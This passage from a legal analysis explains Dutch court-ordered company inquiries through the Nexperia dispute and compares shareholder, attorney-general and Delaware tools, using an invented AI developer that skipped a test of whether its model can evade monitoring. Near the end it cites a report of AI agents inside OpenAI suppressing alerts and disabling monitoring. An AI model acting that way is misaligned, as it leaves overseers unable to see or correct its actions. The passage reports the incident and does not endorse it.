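The court orders an inquiry only if there are well-founded reasons to doubt that the company has followed a proper policy or conducted its affairs properly (Article 2:350(1)). The petitioner doesn't have to prove mismanagement. Common grounds include conflicts of interest that directors handled badly, decisions taken without the required consultation, and a persistent failure to inform shareholders. Suppose a Dutch AI developer's rules required a safety committee to approve every release, and its minutes showed that the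 chief executive had released a model without asking the committee. That would probably be a well-founded reason for doubt, even if the model had harmed nobody.

The petitioner can ask for immediate measures at any stage (Article 2:349a(2)). The court grants them if the state of the company or the interests of the investigation require them. It can suspend a director, appoint a temporary one with a deciding vote, suspend a board resolution or transfer shares to an administrator. In the example, the court could suspend the resolution that allowed the release. If the court has not yet ordered an inquiry, it must first provisionally find that there are well-founded reasons for doubt (Article 2:349a(3)).

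The investigators can inspect the company's books, records and data (Article 2:351(1)), and if the company refuses, they can ask a supervising judge for access (Article 2:352(1)). AMS Advocaten's *The investigation and the investigator* describes interviews with directors, accountants and employees as essential to the work. The investigators could therefore compare a safety committee's minutes with test logs and staff messages, which a Delaware shareholder can rarely get under Section 220.

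The company pays for the investigation, up to a maximum that the court sets and can later raise (Article 2:350(3)). The investigators don't start until they have received the budgeted amount. If the petitioners had no reasonable grounds, the company can ask the court to make them pay. It can also try to recover the cost from a director or employee who was responsible for mismanagement (Article 2:354).

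The parties and the court receive the report, but the public normally does not, though the court can let outsiders read all or part of it. A user of the company's models or a former employee who was not a party might never learn what the investigators found.

A second phase begins if someone entitled to do so asks the court, within two months of the report's filing, to find that mismanagement occurred (Article 2:355(2)). The court can then impose any of six remedies (Article 2:356):

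- suspending or annulling a resolution;
- suspending or dismissing directors;
- appointing temporary directors;
- setting aside parts of the company's articles for a time;
- transferring shares temporarily to an administrator;
- dissolving the company.

The company can't reverse these remedies by passing its own resolution. The court does not award damages for mismanagement in this phase, so someone who wants money from a director has to bring a separate case, though the report may help them. The losing side can appeal only to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews questions of law and whether the Enterprise Chamber gave adequate reasons.

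### How the Nexperia case began

Nexperia makes basic chips such as transistors and diodes and does not develop AI. The dispute concerns money, control and industrial security, not AI safety. The case shows how quickly a Dutch court can intervene in a company and how much trouble can follow.

Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) recounts that from 2023 Nexperia negotiated with the Dutch economic affairs ministry over protecting its technology and reorganising its governance. Before the government intervened, other board members already suspected Zhang of favouring his Chinese companies at Nexperia's expense and had considered going to court.

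On September 30, 2025, the minister used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to order Nexperia not to change its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for a year. In a letter published by the Dutch senate, the minister accused the chief executive of moving production resources, money and knowledge to a foreign entity of his own.

The other directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber the next day, October 1. They acted on the company's behalf, so they needed neither a minimum shareholding nor a letter of objection (Hennis, 2025, *Nexperia*). Within hours, the court granted immediate measures without hearing from Zhang or Wingtech. It had never before granted such measures without hearing the other side. It held an emergency hearing within days, and on October 7 it again found provisional reasons to doubt Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended.

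The court barred Zhang from acting as a director, gave a temporary non-executive director a deciding vote on the board, and transferred all but one of the company's shares to an independent administrator. Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, kept a single share so it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. The court also ordered everyone to keep the case secret while they looked for a solution, but lifted the order after Wingtech announced the measures on social media.

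The first public hearing took place on January 14, 2026. According to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026), lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech portrayed Zhang as a successful businessman guiding the company through geopolitical trouble. Nexperia's lawyer replied that Wingtech's conduct since October showed it was willing to put other interests ahead of Nexperia's.

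On February 11 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered an inquiry into Nexperia and kept the immediate measures in place. According to its English statement, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court would shortly appoint two investigators to examine how the company handled conflicts of interest, how its board made decisions, its dealings with the Dutch government, and its disputes with its Chinese affiliates.

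### Why a conflict of interest and broken commitments were enough

The conflict of interest involved orders worth €200 million. The court's provisional view was that Zhang had told Nexperia to place them with a Chinese company he controlled, for products that Nexperia didn't need and couldn't use. The Chinese company was losing money, and the court thought Zhang was trying to cover its losses. A director with interests on both sides of a deal may still make a good decision, but someone without that conflict should check it. In February the court found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care, which was enough to justify an inquiry.

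Nexperia had also promised the Dutch state that it would set up a supervisory board with decision-making powers, but it did not. Such a board might have questioned the €200 million of orders. Shortly before the petition, Zhang dismissed a fellow director and several other important managers, who could have questioned the orders too.

In February the court cited further grounds for an investigation. It saw signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation when sanctions threatened, that the company had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry, and that it had restricted the powers of its European managers. The court has not found that mismanagement took place.

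Under a similar test, a broken safety commitment would be stronger evidence if it concerned who could check management. If managers at OpenAI withheld test results from the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, a court could doubt that the company was making decisions properly, and the court wouldn't first have to decide whether the model was dangerous. A missed deadline for publishing a safety report would be weaker evidence, unless it was part of a pattern.

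### The present state of the inquiry

By mid-November 2026, nine months after the order, the investigators had published no findings, and Wingtech was still trying to stop the inquiry. On November 26, 2025, Wingtech had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court against the measures imposed that October, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. The outcome of that appeal does not appear to be public.

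In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, China, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control of the company. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported that the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets in August. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia has sued Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese business in the Netherlands and estimates its losses at $2 billion.

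On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber imposed more measures. It ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims within seven days, according to a Wingtech filing described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech wanted the inquiry called off in one claim, and all of Nexperia's shares for free if the inquiry continued in the other. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

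The court can control Nexperia's Dutch parent company, but it has less power over the group's operations in China. The officials it appointed say that Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries have in effect separated from the rest of the group and that Wingtech now controls them. Investigators may have trouble getting records or witnesses from those subsidiaries. The same problem could arise with an AI developer whose parent company is in one country and whose test logs are in another.

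### Objections to acting before the facts are known

Wingtech objected that the court had made its first decisions in a single day without hearing the company. Hennis thought such a ruling could conflict with the right to a fair hearing, and that transferring the shares raised a problem under the protection of property in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court replied that American export restrictions and the minister's order put Nexperia in immediate danger, so it had to freeze the situation until it could hold a hearing a few days later. It added that Yuching still owns the shares and has lost only its majority of the votes while the proceedings last.

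A freeze of a few days is easier to defend than one of more than a year. Zhang has been suspended since October 2025 without a finding of mismanagement. The appointed officials are asking whether outside investors would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its ownership. But Wingtech alleges they proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. If a temporary measure leads to a permanent change of ownership, a later report in Zhang's favour might not help him much.

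Wingtech also objected to the Dutch state's role. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the court proceedings "completely separate" from the minister's order, and the court said in February that the order had not influenced its decision. But the order was among the reasons for acting urgently in October. A chief executive could fairly worry about being suspended because a government created an emergency and directors took advantage of it.

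The intervention also failed to restore calm at the company. A rift opened between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and the others after the October measures, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations in response to the minister's order. *The courts won't resolve the Nexperia conflict* (van Gerven, 2026) predicts that an inquiry will take at least a year and suggests that little of Nexperia may be left by then. At an AI developer, staff could make a suspension unworkable much faster by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

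However, evidence can be lost while a court waits for proof. A chief executive who stays in charge can dismiss witnesses, limit what investigators see and complete the transactions they are investigating. Zhang had already dismissed managers before the petition. An AI developer could release a model's weights to the public, which no court could later undo. The case for an urgent order is therefore strongest when the order would stop an irreversible step or protect evidence, and a court could often do that without removing anyone.

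### Similar procedures in other countries

In the other countries below, investigators generally have a narrower job, and the courts do not take over the company during the inquiry. The thresholds come from each country's statute.

| Country and rule | Who can apply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Companies Act 1985, sections 431 and 432 | 200 shareholders, or holders of 10% of the shares | Good reason for an investigation |
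| Germany: Stock Corporation Act, section 142 | Holders of 1% of the capital, or of shares with a nominal value of €100,000 | Facts that justify suspecting dishonesty or a gross breach of the law or the articles |
| Canada: Business Corporations Act, section 229 | Any holder of the company's securities | Signs of fraud, dishonesty, or unfair treatment of a security holder |
| Switzerland: Code of Obligations, articles 697c and 697d | Holders of 10% of the capital or votes, or 5% at a listed company | A plausible breach of the law or the articles that could harm the company or its shareholders |
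| Japan: Companies Act, article 358 | Holders of 3% of the votes or shares | Sufficient grounds to suspect misconduct or a serious breach of the law or the articles |
| France: Commercial Code, article L. 225-231 | Holders of 5% of the capital | A specific management decision that the company has not satisfactorily explained |

In the **UK**, shareholders apply to the government, which appoints the inspectors. The government must appoint them if a court declares that it should, and it can act on its own if it suspects fraud or misconduct. Inspectors can question people under oath, but governments now rarely appoint them. These rules cover Stability AI, a British private limited company that makes image generators, and Google DeepMind's British company. Outside investors could not apply for an inquiry into the DeepMind company, however, because they own shares in Alphabet, not in that company.

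**Germany** requires shareholders to ask a general meeting for a special audit before they go to court. The auditors' report then goes into the public commercial register, which makes it much easier to obtain than a Dutch report. The rule applies to stock corporations but not to private companies known as GmbHs, so it does not cover Aleph Alpha, a GmbH that develops language models. DeepL, which builds translation models, is a European company (SE), a form that generally follows the rules for stock corporations.

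**Canada** sets no minimum shareholding for applicants, so one share can be enough, although judges treat an investigation as an exceptional remedy. Cohere, which develops language models in Toronto, is a Canadian corporation, but an applicant would need to check whether it is incorporated federally or in Ontario, which has a similar rule.

**Switzerland** also makes shareholders use their ordinary information rights and ask a general meeting for an inquiry before going to court. The country has no leading commercial developer of large language models. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built its best-known model, Apertus, and they have no shareholders.

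**Japan**'s inspectors report to the court and can examine subsidiaries if they need to. The rule covers ordinary stock companies (*kabushiki kaisha*), including the developers Sakana AI and Preferred Networks.

**France** lets shareholders put written questions to management and ask a judge to appoint an expert if they get no satisfactory answer within a month. The expert examines particular decisions, not the whole company. The rule covers simplified joint-stock companies (SAS) such as Mistral AI, because the Commercial Code does not exclude them. ASML, which makes chip-making equipment, took about 11% of Mistral in 2025, so it could apply without other shareholders unless later investments have greatly diluted its stake.

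Some of these legal tests are hard to meet when a company has broken a voluntary safety policy. In Germany, Switzerland or Japan, a shareholder would normally have to link the broken policy to a breach of the law, the company's articles or directors' duties. The European Union's AI Act makes this easier in Germany because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping a safety test might break the law. In France, the shareholder could ask about the decision to skip the test.

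### Whether these procedures can reach American developers

These rules mostly apply to companies formed under the law of the country concerned. A Dutch shareholder of OpenAI Group or Anthropic can't petition the Enterprise Chamber, even if the company sells subscriptions in the Netherlands, because both companies are Delaware corporations.

The UK is a partial exception. Section 453 of its Companies Act 1985 allows the government to appoint inspectors to investigate an overseas company that does business in Britain, although the company's shareholders cannot start the process. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, but they could argue that only their British subsidiaries do business in Britain. The government would also have difficulty forcing witnesses in San Francisco to attend.

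A foreign subsidiary is easier to reach, but its American parent normally owns all its shares, so there is no minority shareholder to apply. Irish law avoids this problem by letting a director or creditor of an Irish company ask the High Court to appoint inspectors, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries. But the inspectors would start with the subsidiary's own affairs, such as its contracts with European customers, and might find nothing about a test that managers in California had cancelled.

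Investigating a subsidiary that does the research would reveal more. Google DeepMind employs many of its researchers in Britain. If its British company ran a disputed safety test, inspectors could find the people and records they needed without investigating Alphabet. They would still have to establish whether the final decision to release the model was made in London or California.

Japan's rule on inspectors does not apply to OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary because it is a *godo kaisha*, a legal form that resembles an LLC.

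### What Delaware offers instead

Delaware's courts can decide who validly holds office in a company and can sometimes appoint an outsider to run it, but they do not generally appoint someone just to investigate what happened.

Section 225 of the corporation law lets a shareholder, a director, or an officer whose position is in dispute ask the Court of Chancery whether an election, appointment, removal or resignation was valid. These cases move quickly because a company needs to know who its directors are. Suppose Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust removed a director, and the director refused to leave, arguing that the trustees had not followed their own rules. The court could examine the trustees' vote and the documents behind it, but it would look at the director's record on safety only if that affected the validity of the removal.

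Altman's removal in November 2023 could have led to a similar case about notice and voting, but that case would not have settled whether he had misled the board.

Under section 225(c), the court can also remove a director who has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties or found in another judgment to have breached the duty of loyalty. The court must first find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the company. A Delaware court can therefore use this power only after an earlier case has ended, whereas a Dutch court can suspend a director at the beginning of a case.

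A custodian is the closest Delaware equivalent of the officials at Nexperia. Under section 226, any shareholder can ask the court to appoint one if:

1. the shareholders are so divided that they can't elect directors;
2. the directors are so divided that the business faces irreparable injury, and the shareholders can't end the division;
3. the company has abandoned its business without taking steps to dissolve.

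The best-known recent example is TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could not agree on how to run it. In 2015 the Court of Chancery ordered a custodian to oversee its sale, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. The custodian's job was to end the deadlock and did not include reporting on who had caused it.

Nexperia's directors would probably have failed under this rule. They were not shareholders, and Wingtech, which controlled all the votes, could have ended any division on the board by replacing them. They could have tried to make the company sue Zhang for disloyalty and seek an urgent injunction, but he might have dismissed them first. A deadlock is also unlikely at OpenAI, where the nonprofit appoints the directors, or at Anthropic, where the chief executive can normally break a tie.

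Receivers are mainly for insolvent companies. Section 291 lets a shareholder or creditor ask for one, and a receiver can search company records for assets and legal claims. A judge can also appoint a receiver for a solvent company, but only in extreme cases of fraud or gross mismanagement. A court would be very unlikely to appoint one for an AI developer with plenty of money and a functioning board just because it had skipped a safety test.

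### Whether the US should have a similar procedure

The strongest reason to adopt a court-ordered inquiry procedure is that American law makes it hard to get internal evidence before suing. A court-appointed investigator could read engineers' messages long before a derivative plaintiff could, and show the court only the relevant ones. The board would not choose the investigator or set the questions, which OpenAI's board did when it hired WilmerHale. The investigation would also be outside a competitor's control, unlike the one Musk ran through his lawsuit.

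American courts already use independent investigators in some cases. In a large corporate bankruptcy, a creditor can ask for an examiner to investigate fraud or mismanagement. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the judge in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to appoint one, even though FTX's new managers were already investigating. Under section 1603 of California's Corporations Code, if a company refuses a shareholder's lawful request to inspect its records, a court can, for good cause, appoint inspectors to investigate the company's affairs. The section refers expressly to companies incorporated in other states that keep records in California, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

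It is uncertain whether shareholders of AI companies incorporated in Delaware but based in California could use California law to ask a court to appoint inspectors. In *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a shareholder of a Delaware company based in San Francisco had to rely on Delaware's inspection law, not California's. A California appeals court had earlier applied its own state's inspection law to an out-of-state company. A shareholder who sought inspectors for OpenAI would probably have to litigate this conflict before an inspection could begin.

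Companies have reasonable objections to a broader procedure. A large investor could threaten an inquiry to win a concession, and the investigation would distract engineers whether or not it found anything. Investigators would also see unreleased models, trade secrets and details of security flaws. A Dutch report may remain private, so the public might not benefit. An inquiry can also take six months or more, which is a long time at a company that releases several models a year.

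Deciding who can apply would also be difficult. A one percent threshold would exclude nearly everyone, since one percent of Anthropic at its $1.5 trillion valuation would be $15 billion. A threshold of $20 million, close to the Dutch alternative for listed companies, would let many pension funds apply, but also more opportunistic investors. Letting an official apply in the public interest would help when no shareholder wanted to slow down a profitable company. Attorneys general can already issue subpoenas, but a court-appointed investigator might get fuller answers than California says it got from OpenAI.

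Most objections to the Nexperia case concern the immediate measures, and an American legislature could adopt the inquiry without those measures. It could let a judge appoint technical and legal investigators, order the company to preserve evidence, and require a public summary that left out dangerous details. The judge would need separate proof of urgent harm to suspend an executive or stop a release. Requiring that proof would make the process less effective against a chief executive who obstructed the inquiry, but it would avoid punishing one whom the investigators later cleared.

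Delaware is unlikely to be the first state to let shareholders ask a court for an independent inquiry. It narrowed their inspection rights in 2025, and it competes for incorporations with Texas and Nevada, which make it harder to investigate directors. If Delaware allowed these inquiries, some companies might reincorporate elsewhere. A federal law for developers of the most powerful models would avoid that problem, since a company could not escape it by moving to another state.

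## Choosing and combining the tools in a safety dispute

The best tool for investigating a broken safety commitment depends on the company's legal form, who is willing to act and what evidence they already have. In the invented case below, the company's legal form changes while the facts stay much the same.

### The invented case

Fernhill, an AI developer in San Francisco, has published a policy on releasing models. If its safety committee asks for a delay, Fernhill must postpone the release unless the full board hears the committee's reasons and overrules it. Two of the seven directors form the committee. On March 2 they ask for six more weeks to test whether a new model, Fern, can evade monitoring. On March 9 the chief executive briefs the rest of the board while both committee members are away. The directors discuss the launch but don't vote, and Fernhill releases Fern online a week later.

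Lee, an engineer who prepared the briefing slides, leaves the company in April. Lee says the chief executive asked for a slide stating that the committee had withdrawn its request. Lee also remembers a March 8 email in which a committee member repeated the request, but has no copy. The committee's members assume the board overruled them. Nobody has reported harm from the model.

Lee may be wrong about what happened. The other committee member might have withdrawn the request by phone on the morning of the briefing. To find out, an investigator needs the slides, the email, and testimony from the chief executive and both committee members.

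### The tools compared

| | Internal inquiry | Records demand (Delaware) | Derivative suit (Delaware) | Private charity suit (California) | Attorney general's investigation | Dutch inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The board | Any shareholder | Someone who has held shares since before the events | A director, an officer, or someone with a contractual or property interest; possibly a donor | The attorney general | Shareholders, the company, a trade union, the advocate general and some others |
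| Threshold | None | One share | Usually none; for a PBC's balancing duty, 2%, or $2 million of stock if that is less and the company is listed | No minimum gift | None | Usually 1% or 10% of capital for shareholders |
| Evidence needed at the start | None | A credible basis for suspicion | Specific facts showing a breach and why the board can't judge it impartially | Facts showing a charitable trust and a breach | None, if the subject is within the office's authority | Well-founded reasons to doubt how the company is run |
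| Records reached | Whatever the board allows | Mostly board and committee papers | Emails and logs, but only in discovery | Emails and logs, but only in discovery | Any relevant records that are not privileged | The company's books, records and data |
| Power to question people | Current staff only | None | Under oath, in discovery | Under oath, in discovery | Under oath | Interviews |
| Interim measures | The board can pause a release | None | A court can grant an injunction | A court can grant an injunction | A court can grant an injunction if the state sues | The court can suspend directors and decisions |
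| Publicity | The board decides | Usually confidential | Court filings are mostly public | Trial evidence is mostly public | Usually private unless the state sues | Rulings are public, but the report normally isn't |
| Typical duration | Three months (WilmerHale) | Four and a half to seven months from suit to a magistrate's report | 18 months to dismissal (Boeing) | 21 months from federal filing to verdict (Musk) | About 12 months for Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring; 47 days from California's September subpoena to its complaint | About four months from petition to order (Nexperia), then often more than six for the inquiry |

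Each duration comes from only one or two cases, and they measure different things. California went from subpoena to complaint in 47 days but has not yet proved its allegations. After 21 months, Musk's lawsuit had produced only a ruling that he had sued too late. The Dutch court took four months to order an inquiry at Nexperia, but it suspended the chief executive on the day it received the petition.

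### If a nonprofit controls a capped-profit company

Suppose Fernhill is an LLC controlled by a nonprofit, as OpenAI's business was until October 2025, and the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The committee's members can act first, because a director can inspect the nonprofit's records without any evidence of wrongdoing, as long as the purpose relates to the director's job. Once Lee describes the slides, a committee member can ask to see them and find out that the board never overruled the committee.

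The test logs belong to the LLC, so the committee's members would need a majority of the board to order the LLC's managers to hand them over. If the other directors refuse, the best alternative is the attorney general, who in California can demand documents from both entities and question the chief executive under oath. A committee member could also sue under the state's charity law.

Investors and employees with profit units have to start with the operating agreement, which may have taken away their right to information. Even if they still have that right, they may have to pay for what they request, since Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023) lets the agreement set rules on "at whose expense" the company provides information. They have no right to the committee's minutes, because those belong to the nonprofit. The public may never see what the attorney general collects.

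### If Fernhill is a private PBC

Now suppose Fernhill is a private Delaware public benefit corporation, and the committee belongs to its own board. The committee's members can still inspect Fernhill's records, which include the test logs because Fernhill runs the business itself. But if Lee exercised stock options before March and still owns at least one share, Lee can now demand records too, without having to rely on the committee.

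A sworn account of preparing the slides should give Lee a credible basis for suspicion. Lee could probably get the minutes of the committee's March 2 meeting and of the board's briefing. Access to the slides is less certain because the directors didn't vote, so Fernhill could argue that the slides were not connected with any board action.

To get the March 8 email, Lee would have to show a compelling need. Holmes and colleagues cite a 2022 ruling that allowed shareholders of the chipmaker NVIDIA to see officers' emails because the shareholders had made "specific and concrete" allegations that officers discussed the subject. The court applied an older, easier test, but Lee can also be specific by giving the email's date, sender and content. Lee probably couldn't get staff chats or test logs until discovery.

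Lee's best evidence makes a derivative suit harder. If the chief executive deceived the other directors, they have a good defence, because the law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. They could then probably judge impartially whether Fernhill should sue the chief executive, so a court would leave the decision to them. Lee has a better chance of suing on the company's behalf if at least four of the seven directors knew the slide was false. The minutes might show what the directors knew, which is one reason to get them before suing.

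Lee also probably owns too little stock to sue over the balancing duty, and would have to prove bad faith in an ordinary oversight claim.

### If Fernhill's shares are listed

Listing the shares makes it easier for other investors to act. Even if Lee owned no stock, a pension fund could demand records, using Lee's sworn statement or a press report of Lee's account as its credible basis. If the fund held $2 million of stock, it could sue over the balancing duty. It could argue that the directors failed to inform themselves about the danger to the public, since none of them asked the absent committee members why they had wanted a delay.

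A listed company's public filings can also provide evidence. If Fernhill told investors that the committee reviewed every launch, but its minutes recorded no review of Fern, the fund could use the discrepancy to argue for substitute records. For this reason, Holmes and colleagues advise companies to keep their records consistent with their public statements. But the argument can fail, as it did for Dayforce's shareholders, who pointed to a similar gap and did not get the notes they wanted.

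The fund would probably have to keep the records confidential, so Lee might not see them. Lee should also avoid trading Fernhill's shares while holding undisclosed information about the launch, because that could be illegal insider trading.

### If Fernhill is a Dutch company

Suppose instead that Fernhill is a private company in Amsterdam. If its board believes Lee, it can petition the Enterprise Chamber on the company's behalf, as Nexperia's directors did. Shareholders can also petition. They usually have to meet a 10% threshold, but the articles of a company with little issued capital can set a lower one, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. As a former employee, Lee can't petition, but could take the evidence to a trade union with members at Fernhill or to the advocate general.

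The committee's written request, the published policy and Lee's statement would probably give the court well-founded reasons for doubt. Investigators could then read the March 8 email and the test logs, and interview the chief executive. The court could suspend the release while they worked.

Dutch law has no derivative suit, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026*, so a shareholder could not claim the company's losses from the chief executive. Hogan Lovells' *M&A Litigation* explains that a petitioner can start an inquiry only against the company, not against individual directors or officers. But the court's temporary measures can bind other people. Evertiq reported that the court imposed measures on individual members of Wingtech's leadership in November 2026.

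Lee would not normally be entitled to read the investigators' report. If Fernhill kept its test logs at a subsidiary in California, the investigators might also have trouble getting them.

### A sensible order

If Fernhill is a Delaware PBC, a sensible sequence would be:

1. **Preserve the evidence in April.** Lee should write a dated account of who said what and which documents exist, and save the policy that was in force on March 16. A lawyer can ask Fernhill to keep its slides, emails, chats and logs. Lee should not take confidential files, because Fernhill might sue over them.
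2. **Note the deadlines.** Lee would generally have three years to sue Fernhill's directors. It is safest to count from the March 9 briefing, the earliest date on which someone might have misled the board.
3. **Complain to the attorney general.** Lee can do this at once, with firmer legal protection than for an interview with a journalist. A list of specific documents and the people who have them would help the state draft a subpoena.
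4. **Demand records in May.** If Fernhill refuses and Lee sues promptly, a magistrate might rule between October and the end of the year.
5. **Decide whom to pursue.** If the records suggest that the directors knew the truth, a derivative suit against them makes sense. If the chief executive deceived them, Lee should take the evidence to the board and ask it to act.

Evidence may be missing even if Fernhill's staff delete nothing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did something similar during tests of Fern, the logs might have gaps, and Lee's account would matter more.

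The complaint to the attorney general and the records demand can proceed at the same time because they produce different evidence. The state can get emails that Lee can't, while Lee's demand doesn't depend on an official's willingness to investigate. Before signing a confidentiality agreement with Fernhill, Lee should ask for an exception that allows reports to the state.

The attorney general may also disclose an investigation publicly, as Bonta did with his subpoena to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Disclosure can alert other shareholders, but they should not wait for the state to finish, because its investigation does not automatically extend their deadlines.

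If Fern is dangerous and still available, this order is too slow, and Lee should ask the attorney general to seek an urgent injunction. In the Dutch case, a petitioner can request immediate measures and the inquiry together. In the capped-profit case, the committee's members and the attorney general should act before any investor does.

### Common mistakes

A demand may go to the wrong entity, such as a company whose nonprofit parent holds the committee's minutes. Section 220 lets a parent company's shareholders inspect a subsidiary's records, but under the text on Counsel Stack, they can't inspect records the parent doesn't already have if doing so would breach an agreement with an outsider. A subsidiary's confidentiality agreement with an outside testing firm could therefore block access to the firm's reports.

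**Errors of form** can be just as damaging. Three siblings who owned stock in FloSports, a sports streaming company run by their brother, wanted financial records to value their shares. LeGrow (2025), in *Floreani v. FloSports, Inc*, recounted what went wrong with their three demands:

- In November 2022 their lawyers emailed a demand for an unnamed "group of investors", without an oath, a power of attorney or proof of ownership.
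- In June 2023 they sent sworn statements dated two weeks before the demand, so FloSports could not tell whether the siblings had sworn to the final text.
- In September 2023 they served a new demand and on the same day asked the court to add it to their case, without waiting the required five business days.

A magistrate thought the people demanding records from FloSports should get most of them, but a judge disagreed, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the people seeking the records in November 2025. FloSports had voluntarily given them some financial information after their first demand, but the court ordered no inspection. The dispute lasted more than three years, which is longer than the time Lee would generally have to file a lawsuit.

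A demand can also be too broad. Lee should ask for the minutes of the March 2 and March 9 meetings and the slides from the briefing. A request for every document about Fern's safety would give Fernhill a reason to refuse, and a shareholder can't get most of the extra documents anyway.

Musk lost because he waited too long to sue, as Swift and Miller reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (2026). Lee would have the same problem after years of hoping that a colleague would find the missing email.

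Suing before gathering records can also cause the suit to fail, as it did for MPower's shareholders. Lee's memory of one slide is enough to justify a records demand, but probably not enough to show what each director knew.

### What the tools cost

Public evidence on cost is scarce, and no totals appear to have been published for Musk's case, California's investigation of OpenAI or the Nexperia inquiry. One available US figure is the $1 million in legal fees that OpenAI asked a judge in July 2026 to make xAI pay over a twice-dismissed trade-secrets suit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). A governance case that reached discovery and a three-week trial would probably cost far more.

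A shareholder normally pays for a records demand. In a derivative suit, the court can award the plaintiff's lawyers a fee if the case benefits the company. But Fern's release has caused no known harm, so Fernhill may have few losses to recover, and a lawyer who gets paid only for winning might turn Lee down. In a Dutch inquiry, the company normally pays for the investigation.

Lee can complain to an attorney general for free, and the state pays for any investigation that follows. For a former employee with a few shares, this may be the only affordable way to get someone to question the chief executive under oath.
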